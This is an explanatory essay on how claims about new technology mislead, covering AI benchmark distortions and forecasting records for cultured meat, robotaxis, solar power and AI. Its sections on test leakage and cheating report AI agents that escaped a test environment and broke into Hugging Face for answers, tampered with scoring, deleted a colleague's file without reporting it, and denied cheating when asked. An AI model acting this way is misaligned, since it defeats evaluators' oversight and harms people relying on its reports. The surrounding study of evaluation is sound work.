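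Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's previous model 52 points in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists the same model at 43 in July. The tester had presumably made the index harder in between, as it did again in October. Comparing April's 52 with Muse Wonder's 44 would therefore make it look as if Meta's models had got worse.

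### How many attempts, and how much computing?

A tester can count a question as solved if the model gets it right on the first try, on any of several tries, or on every try. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. It would score 40% if only the first try counts, about 92% if at least one of five tries must be right (1 − 0.6^5), and about 1% if all five must be right (0.4^5).

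The 92% is a fair figure for a mathematician whose software can check every proof, because wrong answers do almost no harm. The other two figures matter more to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Artificial Analysis generally scores first tries, but one of its additional tests, on data analysis, counts a question only if the model gets it right five times out of five.

Many models can also use more or less computing on a question. A Meta chart shows the scores of Muse Wonder Full and an older model rising as each uses more computing, so each model has a range of scores. A company could compare its own model at the highest setting with a rival's at a lower one. Artificial Analysis prints the setting, such as "xhigh" or "max", beside many scores, so readers can spot such a mismatch.

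Equal treatment is hard to define when models have different prices. Giving each model the same number of tokens leaves cost out of the comparison, while giving each the same amount of money lets the cheaper model work for longer. The Remote Labor Index gave Claude Fable 5, the more expensive model, three times the budget of two other models. This left it room to finish but would make it look better to a buyer who ignores the bill. Access to tools also affects scores. In the index's largest office-work test, agents have up to 500 turns but no internet access, so a company that let its model search the web could report a different score for the same tasks.

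### The best of 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 2025 it had become the best-known ranking of AI models. The site turns votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which one competitor's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the Arena's scale, a model d points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time and a 17-point lead means 52%.

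*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site at the same time, then published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by university labs.

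Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score raises the result, even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits five copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Votes vary by chance, so the copies score 1186, 1195, 1199, 1204 and 1216, which average 1200, but the company publishes only the 1216. A rival model that was submitted once and received its true score of 1210 would rank lower despite being better.

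The average gain depends on the number of copies and on the noise in each score. The table uses two noise levels, a standard deviation of 11 points, which matches the uncertainty range of about plus or minus 21 that the researchers got for their own entries, and one of 5 points, which matches the operators' estimate of the effect.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain, noise of 5 points | Average gain, noise of 11 points |
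|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 11 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

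Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI. It also argued, correctly, that the gap between scores of 1052 and 1069 was within the expected noise. With that much noise, two identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. But a company that can choose which copy to publish benefits from this noise, because it can pick the one with the higher score.

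The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' paper gives simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, objects that these results depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena adds that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. If the 1216 in the example rested on 3,000 votes and the model then collected 27,000 more at its true level, its score would fall to about 1202. But companies announce their rankings at launch, when the model has few new votes.

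Arena also argues that if the versions really differ, picking the best one is what a benchmark is for. That is reasonable if voters want the same things as the customer. But Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena answers that the test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. If it wasn't, this would be another case of two products sharing a name.

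In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison complained that this missed the main point, since a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release. Arena later promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would not get the label, and judging by the table, it could still gain 8 to 17 points from noise alone.

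### When the questions leak

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmark questions and answers appear. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions by itself but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 100% on that fifth and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall, and beat a better model that solves 65% and has memorised none of the answers.

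One way to detect leakage is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand problems designed to match a popular public set. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Leakage can therefore change a ranking without explaining most of the progress in AI.

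Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its questions. People in the industry call doing this to excess "benchmaxxing". Meta discusses complaints about this in its Muse Wonder announcement and reports a test that separates the kinds of task it focused on in training from those it did not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than an earlier model's results would have predicted. This is useful evidence, but Meta chose which tasks counted as unfamiliar.

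Independent testers protect some benchmarks by keeping the questions secret. Artificial Analysis runs one of its nine tests on 657 private tasks, and the security start-up Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair.

Test answers also have to stay secret during the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

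### Models that cheat

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

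| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating can inflate a benchmark score if the scoring doesn't catch it. Suppose a model honestly solves half of the tasks and cheats undetected on 40% of the rest. It will score 70%, beating a model that solves 60% without cheating, even though the first model would be worse to use. METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

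Gray Swan's rates don't show how much any published benchmark score is inflated, because cheating depends on the situation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a third of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A low rate for an agent working alone may therefore underestimate cheating in a team of agents that share their work.

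### What independent testers still need from companies

Independent testers solve several of these problems. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions under the same conditions, and publishes its methods and even unflattering results. In July it put Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 nine points behind the leader, though it had worked with Meta on the evaluation before release.

Testers depend on companies for early access to models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) says that Meta shared the model before its public release, as it had done with earlier versions. Without early access, a tester can't publish on launch day, when most people read about a model. A company that disliked its results could withdraw access, which gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with it. Artificial Analysis' scores for Meta show no sign of favour, but readers can't see results that a tester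 decided not to publish.

Testers also use the companies' models as judges. In its largest office-work test, Artificial Analysis has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark the work. Using models from three developers reduces the risk that a judge favours work by its own developer's models, but it doesn't help if all three miss the same mistake. The Remote Labor Index's overly lenient AI judge shows how large judging errors can be.

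Some tests are possible only if the company changes the model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the institute tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the results show what the models can do if the safeguards fail, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

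Companies can also limit what testers publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its research. Testers have the most freedom with models that anyone can download, such as Amazon's Ergo, because they can run them on their own machines without the developer's permission and test the same version again a year later. Developers can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

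## How often are such predictions wrong, and in which direction?

Outsiders can score a prediction only if somebody has kept its wording and date. A few people have done this for cultured meat and self-driving cars, and in nearly every error they found, the product arrived later than predicted. Official projections for solar panels and many expert forecasts of AI test scores were instead too pessimistic. The difference comes partly from the technologies and partly from who made the forecasts. Companies mostly predicted that their own products would arrive sooner than they did, while people with nothing to sell often underestimated technologies that improved by a steady percentage each year.

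### 273 predictions about cultured meat

In 2021 journalists at *Mother Jones* magazine gathered 186 public predictions about cultured meat, most of them from companies developing it. Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, added 87 more. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, he reported that 84 of the 273 predictions had come due and that nine of those had come true.

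In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), 65 of the predictions that had come due were about when cultured meat would be on sale. Of these, 56 were too optimistic and none was too pessimistic. A January 2022 update to the forum version added the predictions that had expired at the end of 2021, bringing the total that had come due to 90. Ten of those were right and 80 were too optimistic.

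Even the original count of nine successes is generous. Three were predictions only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, which would also have been true if it had never arrived. Mark Post of Mosa Meat had predicted a commercially viable product within seven years, but the nugget that counted as fulfilling this prediction sold at a loss. A fifth was Eat Just's announcement that it would start selling that same week. Excluding these five leaves four successes among the 65 predictions, or about 6%.

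All four predictions came true because of one event, Eat Just's first sale in Singapore in December 2020. One of the four came from Mosa Meat, which still had nothing on the market five years later. Eat Just had already missed two forecasts of its own, a launch by the end of 2018 and then one during 2019.

Upside Foods expected in January 2016 to reach the market within five years, but it took seven and a half. In March 2018 it was aiming to be in high-end restaurants by 2019 and to reach a cost of $3 to $4 a pound by 2021. The restaurant sale came more than five years after that second forecast, so the company's estimate had not improved as the launch got closer.

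### What the count can't show

Dullaghan warns that the collection is probably not representative, that many predictions were too vague to score with confidence, and that few gave a probability. The 80 errors are also not independent, because almost all of them were about the same slow technology. If one company had sold a nugget in 2017, dozens of the wrong predictions would have been right.

Counting before all the predictions have come due also makes forecasters look too optimistic. Suppose that in 2016 a hundred people each name a year for the first sale, spread evenly from 2017 to 2036, and the product arrives in 2026. Forty-five were too early, five were right and 50 were too late, so the group was not optimistic overall. But somebody who counts at the end of 2021 will find that 25 predictions have come due and all of them were too early.

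This effect probably explains only a little of the real result. Of the 113 predictions about market entry that were still open in 2021, only 18 looked more than five years ahead, so there were few long-range predictions that could later prove right. Many of the rest have since come due. Some were probably right, because by 2026 seven companies had clearance to sell and sales were legal in Singapore, the United States and Australia, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (Battle, Bomkamp and colleagues, 2026).

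The researcher Anders Sandberg suggested another reason for the lopsided record. People who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant tend not to publish a date for it, so the published dates come mostly from believers. He also thought the predictors might have been right about the outcome but wrong about how fast it would come.

### Did the sceptics overcorrect?

Rethink Priorities then paid for forecasts from six people with no product to sell: five forecasters with strong records on the prediction site Metaculus and one cultured meat scientist. In late 2021, each spent about 15 hours estimating future annual sales of cultured meat. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* gives their combined probabilities, which cover only meat made mostly of animal cells.

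| Tonnes sold in a year | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

For comparison, the world produces about 545 million tonnes of conventional meat and seafood a year. The panel was asked to assume that no transformative AI would arrive first.

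Two outside reviewers, an economist and a cell biologist, concluded in 2025 that Rethink Priorities' forecasts had been too pessimistic. One complaint was that the group averaged the individual forecasts by converting each probability into odds and taking the geometric mean, which pulls the result towards the low forecasts when most people give a small chance. Two of the six forecasters had put the chance of 50 million tonnes above 40%. For example, if two people say 40% and four say 4%, the simple average is 16%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9.5%.

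The reviewers also found that the reference material had overstated the price of one growth factor a thousandfold, though nobody knows whether this changed any forecast. They thought the question left out the most likely route to market, through luxury foods and blends. That point looks stronger now, because Upside's new chicken is less than half cultivated cells and none of its sales would count towards the panel's totals.

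The reviewers expected new factories to lift output soon, but Believer Meats, one of the companies they named, closed that December. Investment in the industry fell from $989 million in 2021 to $82.6 million in 2025, according to AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive*. The reviewers worried that the gloomy forecast had discouraged donors, which would make it partly self-fulfilling.

Growth rates are another way to judge the panel's forecasts. Upside says it can make about a million pounds (450 tonnes) a year. Reaching 100,000 tonnes by 2031 would mean almost tripling that every year. Reaching 100,000 tonnes by 2051 would take growth of 24% a year, which some technologies have managed. Reaching 50 million tonnes by then would take about 59% a year, or 55% if we start from twice Upside's capacity to allow for other producers. One reviewer agreed that 100,000 tonnes by 2031 was unlikely and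 objected mainly to the panel's 46% probability for 2051, which seemed far too low.

### A sceptic's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and human space flight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He was reacting to forecasts like the ones executives were then making about self-driving cars. Of the 20 such forecasts on a list he has kept, 18 were supposed to come true by the end of 2025, and none did.

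His own predictions have done much better. Some readers called him a pessimist for writing that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also expected a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on a paper that already existed in 2018. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, emerged in that period and were based on such a paper, though he had not known what the next big thing would be. His clear misses were mostly too hopeful. He thought companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but by that summer both companies in the business had paused their flights.

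Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" some year, which makes them easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Like the cultured meat predictions worded as "at least", it can fail only if the technology arrives early. His score is therefore good evidence that he wasn't too pessimistic about the things he listed, but it can't show how accurate his timing was.

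The list also omits Brooks's biggest surprise. In 2018 he made no specific prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in eight years. Eight years later its total was 582. Brooks describes this as sustained growth of 38% a year, which matches the growth in the running total of launches, and admits that he did not foresee it. His predictions about Starship, the company's next rocket, erred in the other direction. They were too optimistic, although far more cautious than those of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX.

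Some of his scoring is debatable. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would be something "beyond deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers). But he describes language models as built on the same kind of network with many more layers, which suggests that the next big thing was more deep learning.

Brooks does not count Waymo as disproving his prediction about driverless taxis before 2032, partly because people still help its cars. In his summer 2026 review, he did count services with remote helpers when judging a different prediction, that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. That prediction still looks likely to hold, since Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining argument would be that Waymo chooses exactly where its cars stop.

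Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. If a request takes 30 seconds to answer, assistants working without a pause could handle at most about one every three miles. Brooks's figure of one every few miles is therefore possible, but the real rate could be much lower.

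Waymo says its remote staff do not drive, because its cars can reject their advice. The newsletter Changing Lanes agrees, and compares this to a quiz contestant phoning a friend. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a car waiting for help may drop for a few seconds from Level 4 automation, where it needs no human driver, to Level 2, where a person must supervise. The two sides largely agree about what happens on the road but disagree about what to call it. The lesson for forecasters is to write down in advance whether a taxi with remote helpers will count.

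### Three technologies famous for being late

People discuss the forecasts for cultured meat, air taxis and robotaxis because so many of them failed, so these three cases can't show how often new technologies disappoint. Several readers of Dullaghan's count made a similar point and wanted the same exercise done for rockets, biofuels and plant-based meat.

Solar power is the best-known case of predictions that were too pessimistic. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them using the kind of models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

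| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after ten years, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 |
| 6% (above every projection) | $54 |
| 15% (what happened) | $20 |

The modellers presented these figures as projections of what would follow from a set of assumptions, not as forecasts. But some of those assumptions were pessimistic guesses. Many models included a floor cost that solar could never go below, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Official projections of battery costs were also too high.

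Solar is not typical either. Way and colleagues find that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Anyone who cites solar panels to argue that cultured meat must become cheap has also picked a convenient example. The Rethink Priorities panel disagreed about this.

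The forecasters also had different interests. The people who were too pessimistic about solar were modellers who weren't selling panels, while the cultured meat predictions came mostly from companies that needed investors. The technology, the forecasters' interests, or both could therefore explain why the two records differ.

### Why panels got cheaper and power stations did not

Two simple rules forecast costs better than most alternatives. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, so cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is that total and b measures how fast producers learn.

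Suppose that, under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Solar energy production has grown by about 44% a year for 30 years, so it has doubled roughly every 1.9 years, and the cost would fall by about 11% a year. If production grew by only 10% a year, doubling would take more than seven years and the cost would fall by 3% a year. A cost forecast based on Wright's law is therefore also a sales forecast, which is a problem for an industry that is waiting for lower costs before it builds factories.

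Even a successful technology can have a part that doesn't improve. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the cost of solar and wind power into components. Solar modules and the rest of a solar installation have each become about 12% cheaper a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, and solar power to reach about $8 by 2050.

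If part of a product's cost never falls, that part soon makes up most of the total. If half of a $100 product gets 12% cheaper every year and the other half stays the same, the product costs $64 after ten years and $54 after 20. If both halves get 12% cheaper every year, it costs $28 after ten years and $8 after 20.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by the size and price of one unit. Small, cheap units made in large numbers, such as solar panels, tended to spread and get cheaper faster than big plants such as nuclear power stations, since each extra unit is another chance to learn. In 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to grow with size for hydro, nuclear and thermal plants, and to shrink with size for solar and wind, which builders assemble from standard parts.

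Unit size accounts for only about a third of the variation in how fast costs fell. Cars are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because they needed roads and a different way of organising towns. Air taxis may also spread slowly, because they need vertiports.

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, attribute the differences to how complex a design is and how much each buyer needs it customised. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), engineers can't easily test a very complex machine in a laboratory, so they improve it slowly from experience in the field. It adds that much of what they learn from a customised project is of no use at the next site.

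These studies are about energy, but the same two questions can be asked of other technologies. The table is a rough attempt.

| Technology | What producers repeat | What they have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Identical modules | Permits and installation at each site |
| Cultured meat | Batches in a tank they have mastered | The process, in each larger tank |
| Air taxis | Identical aircraft | Landing sites and permits in each city |
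| Robotaxis | Cars and software | Mapping and local approval in each city |
| AI models | Exact copies of a model | Connections, permissions and checks at each employer |

In the middle column, AI looks more like solar power than any of the other three technologies, but in the right-hand column it looks more like a customised technology. Its test scores and its effect on offices may therefore follow different curves.

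### Where AI forecasters were too cautious

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares those forecasts with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 13% | 50% |
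| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70% | 67% |

Even within AI, the forecasts were wrong in both directions. The forecasters expected MATH scores to reach about 50% only in 2025, but four years of predicted progress took less than one year. Progress was slower than they expected on the last test, which measures how well a model resists attack.

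In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger tournament with experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. The institute's follow-up found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, but had been too optimistic about cheap hydrogen made with renewable power.

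In another of the institute's studies, the typical expert thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. A model matched such a team when researchers ran the test in 2025. In November 2026, four years after that first tournament, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

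Like the solar modellers, the forecasters had no stake in selling the technology. They may also have expected AI to improve by a few points a year, as mature technologies do. But their questions were not a random sample of what AI might do. Tournament questions need clear answers, and AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer or a published answer can show whether it succeeded.

### Where claims about AI ran ahead

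Predictions about whole jobs have been less accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, vacancies were at a record high, and average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

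Hinton's prediction was more accurate about image analysis than about radiologists' jobs. Regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but by one estimate radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They spend the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant image analysis, and that he was right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

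In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Late that year DX, a company that measures software development, put AI's share of the code its customers adopted at a little over a fifth. Amodei said the prediction had by then come true inside Anthropic. It was fairly accurate for Anthropic, the industry leader, but far too high for the industry as a whole, and a listener in March could not have told which he meant.

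OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". This prediction is hard to score because nobody has agreed how much change is material. One of the most careful early studies, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had not changed their pay or hours by more than about 1%. Its data end in 2024, before agents were in wide use, so it does not test Altman's claim.

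### What sets the pace?

If tests keep surprising forecasters while workplaces change slowly, what happens in the next few years depends on which of the two matters more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which takes longer. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

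Others think AI could shorten the wait by speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. As that estimate became public, a post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence* pointed out that if such acceleration compounds, what the post called a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether a speedup in research compounds depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. If each later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many would fit within 24 months. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the last, each takes 12 months, and research gets steadily faster without exploding.

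If a fifth of research work can't go any faster, for example because researchers must wait for experiments to run, research overall can't become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will find ways around such limits, perhaps by choosing better experiments. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence.

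Both sides could be right for a while. An AI laboratory can adopt its own tools within days and test code by running it, while a hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients. The pace of progress in one is therefore weak evidence about the pace in the other.

National statistics are inconclusive. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026), output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and about equal to the average since 1947. This should discourage anyone who expected AI to have transformed the whole economy by now.

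But the figure could hide a substantial effect. Suppose AI helps with a fifth of all working hours and makes those hours 15% more productive. Output per hour rises by 3%, or about one percentage point a year if the change takes three years. Productivity growth often moves by that much for other reasons, such as a recession or a shift between industries, so an economist looking only at overall growth could not pick out AI's share.

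The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that investment in AI was one of the reasons. Building a data centre adds to output straight away, whether or not anyone later uses it productively, so this growth can't settle the argument either.

Computers took a long time to show up in productivity statistics. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in those statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. An ordinary productivity figure in 2026 is therefore compatible with AI having a large effect later, but it doesn't help predict when.

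## How should a forecaster correct for these distortions?

A forecaster should start with what the company measured and add what it left out, then predict capability, reliability, cost and use separately, starting each prediction from how similar claims turned out. An announcement should change those predictions much only if firms that will succeed are far more likely to make it than firms that will fail. Cutting every company figure in half would not work, because past errors ran in different directions. Cultured meat companies nearly always named launch dates that were too early, while forecasts of AI test scores were often too low.

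### Restate the claim, then rebuild the number

The forecaster should first rewrite the claim as a plain statement of what somebody measured. For example, "Upside Foods can make a million pounds of cultivated chicken a year" becomes "Upside has tanks that, if fully used, could yield a million pounds a year of a food that is less than half chicken cells". The longer version makes it obvious that the claim leaves out the company's actual output and costs. It also keeps people from arguing about a claim the company never made.

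The next step is to add back the missing costs, the test conditions and the denominator, which is the number of attempts, miles or customers behind the result. Leaving out an unknown cost treats it as zero, which is rarely the best guess. Suppose a company reports a cost of $10 a kilogram without labour, and labour makes up 20% to 60% of the total at similar plants. The full cost is then between $12.50 and $25. The product is cheaper than a rival's at $30 whatever the exact labour share, but if rivals spend $15, the comparison depends on that share, and the forecaster could ask the company for it.

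### Four forecasts instead of one

Best-case capability is what a system can do at least once under good conditions, and dependable performance is what it does nearly every time. Full cost is everything spent to produce a usable result, including overhead. Actual use is how much ordinary customers buy.

These four milestones can arrive years apart. The near-perfect ride in one of Google's cars happened about six years before the public could ride without a driver, and outsiders still can't work out what a ride costs to provide. Someone who forecast in 2015 that "robotaxis will work by 2020" could have been right or wrong, depending on which milestone they meant.

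The way tries are counted can change scores a lot, even on a single test. On Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions, the five best models solved every group of questions when Kelly and colleagues counted the best of four tries. When every try had to be right, the same models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

### Start from similar cases

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan even when they know similar projects ran late. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), they concluded that ignoring the spread of past outcomes is "perhaps the major source of error in forecasting".

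*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's favourite example. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and every member guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his own guess. The team finished eight years later.

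Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a method called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, measures how far their costs or dates missed the original estimates, and adjusts the new estimate by the same amount. This moves the estimate towards the average of past cases and widens the range around it.

According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), railway planners should add 40% to their cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and about 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten. A railway estimated at £4 billion would therefore need a budget of £5.6 billion or £6.7 billion.

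Planners in Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have used the method, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016), but that doesn't prove it works. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says it has been more accurate than conventional forecasting, but there Flyvbjerg is judging his own method. An early use, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh, raised an estimate of £320 million to about £400 million. That correction was in the right direction but far too small, since the line the city eventually built, on a changed route, cost £776 million.

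The hard part is choosing the comparison group, because forecasters can pick one that fits what they already expect, such as solar panels if they think AI will spread quickly or nuclear power stations if they doubt it. It helps to choose before reading the announcement, and to try two groups and see how much the answer changes. None of the 18 self-driving forecasts that had come due on Brooks's list was right, but with so few cases, the next one could still be. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of one in 20, or 5%.

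A company may know something that the average of past cases does not capture. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) therefore has the forecaster rate how predictable such outcomes are, from zero to one. To get the corrected estimate, the forecaster subtracts the average from the company's estimate, multiplies the result by that rating, and adds the average back. Suppose a company expects to launch in two years, similar products took six on average, and the forecaster rates predictability at 0.3. The corrected estimate is 6 + 0.3 × (2 − 6), or 4.8 years. Ideally the 0.3 comes from comparing earlier forecasts with results, but usually it is a judgement. The six-year average also excludes products that never launched, so the forecaster needs a separate probability of never launching, as Kahneman's team would have.

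### When nobody has built one before

A reference class is hard to find for the first factory of its kind. In 1981 Merrow, Phillips and Myers studied this problem for the research organisation RAND, in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. They collected cost estimates and results from around 40 plants in industries such as chemicals and energy. They attributed most of the error in the estimates to how much of the technology was new, how complex the plant was, and how well its owners had defined the project when they made the estimate. Estimates made while a process was still in the laboratory were the least accurate.

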